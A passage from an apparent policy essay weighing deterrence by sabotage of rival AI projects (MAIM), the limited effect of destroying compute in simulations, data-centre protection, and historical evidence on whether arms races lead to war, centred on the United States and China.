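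| Sabotage could start a war | Any race to superintelligence creates that danger, and agreed steps of escalation would reduce it |
| A determined rival would carry on | It would have to spend more on protection and might choose safer methods |

The first reply is only partly convincing. Labs already use AI for much of their research, and no clear signal will mark the point when human contributions stop mattering. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* argues that the proposed red lines are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. Vague threats have worked in other fields, but a government is more likely to misread one when it cannot see what its rival is doing.

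It is also unclear how much sabotage would achieve. *Can the U.S. and China deny AI* simulates attacks on each country's compute and finds that destroying 50–90% of it in a single attack changes the timetable very little, because both countries add so many new chips. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and expects 150 more within a year. If it loses 90, the new deliveries still bring it to 160.

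Destroying chip factories as well would cause a longer delay, but mostly if it happened before there was clear evidence of a dangerous model. In the simulation, an attack in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years. The government under attack could also recover much of the loss by giving its remaining chips to its leading lab, so an attack meant to slow a rival could push it into a single national project. The simulation assumes that the country keeps building data centres at the planned rate. Frightened investors might build more slowly, which would lengthen the delay.

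Mazarr's more basic criticism, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, is that MAIM asks each side to be ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. Nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had to hurry. Under MAIM, a state that expected sabotage would have reason to hide its project or finish it sooner, and its rival would have reason to act earlier.

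*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that better security could make covert sabotage impossible. The threat of missiles would then be the only deterrent. Carrying out that threat would be much harder for China than striking Amazon was for Iran, because China would have to hit dozens of sites in a country that could destroy Chinese cities in return.

The two sides of this debate give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening them in ways that look like preparation for dominance, because MAIM works only if projects remain vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse and protect them, keep up in AI, improve its intelligence about China and promise not to attack first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise puts surviving the transition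 ahead of winning a race.

Mazarr's advice fits the two-period model better, because a declining state has little reason to attack today if the attack is unlikely to work. But protection does not remove the fear behind the attack, and a rival could see a buried data centre as proof of bad intentions. Governments would need a way to check what happens inside, which Hendrycks and Khoja also want. Spying and minor sabotage will probably continue under either policy. They may slow a project, but neither side should rely on them to stop one.

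### Do arms races cause wars?

Many sceptics reject the comparison with an arms race. Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in 2021 that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, and that military spending on it was too small to count as an arms race. A country cannot stockpile intelligence as it stockpiles warheads, and a hospital's use of AI threatens nobody. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) sees five contests instead of one race, so a country that lost one could still do well in the others.

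Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances that reach some fields years before others. A new weapon would still need testing, factories and trained soldiers. Such gradual change would make a single moment of defeat less likely, and with it the sudden shift in power that could cause a preventive war. But AI is also difficult to measure, which makes arms control harder because diplomats cannot agree to equal numbers of it.

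Even real arms races often end without a war. The United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons for four decades and never fought each other directly. Britain had largely won its naval race with Germany by 1912, and the crisis that brought them to war two years later began in the Balkans.

Statistical studies disagree about whether arms races lead to war. Michael Wallace found in 1979 that 23 of the 28 serious disputes between great powers that followed an arms race led to war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Paul Diehl measured arms races differently in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of the disputes that followed an arms race escalated to war, and that most of the wars began without an arms race. States also arm because they expect to fight, so a link between arms races and war does not prove that the weapons caused the war.

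Later research by Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl, published in 2011, suggests that arms races are more dangerous between established rivals, which have old disputes to fight over and reasons to assume the worst of each other. The United States and China are such rivals, and Taiwan is one of their disputes. Competition between their AI companies is therefore more likely to make an existing dispute harder to settle than to start a war by itself.
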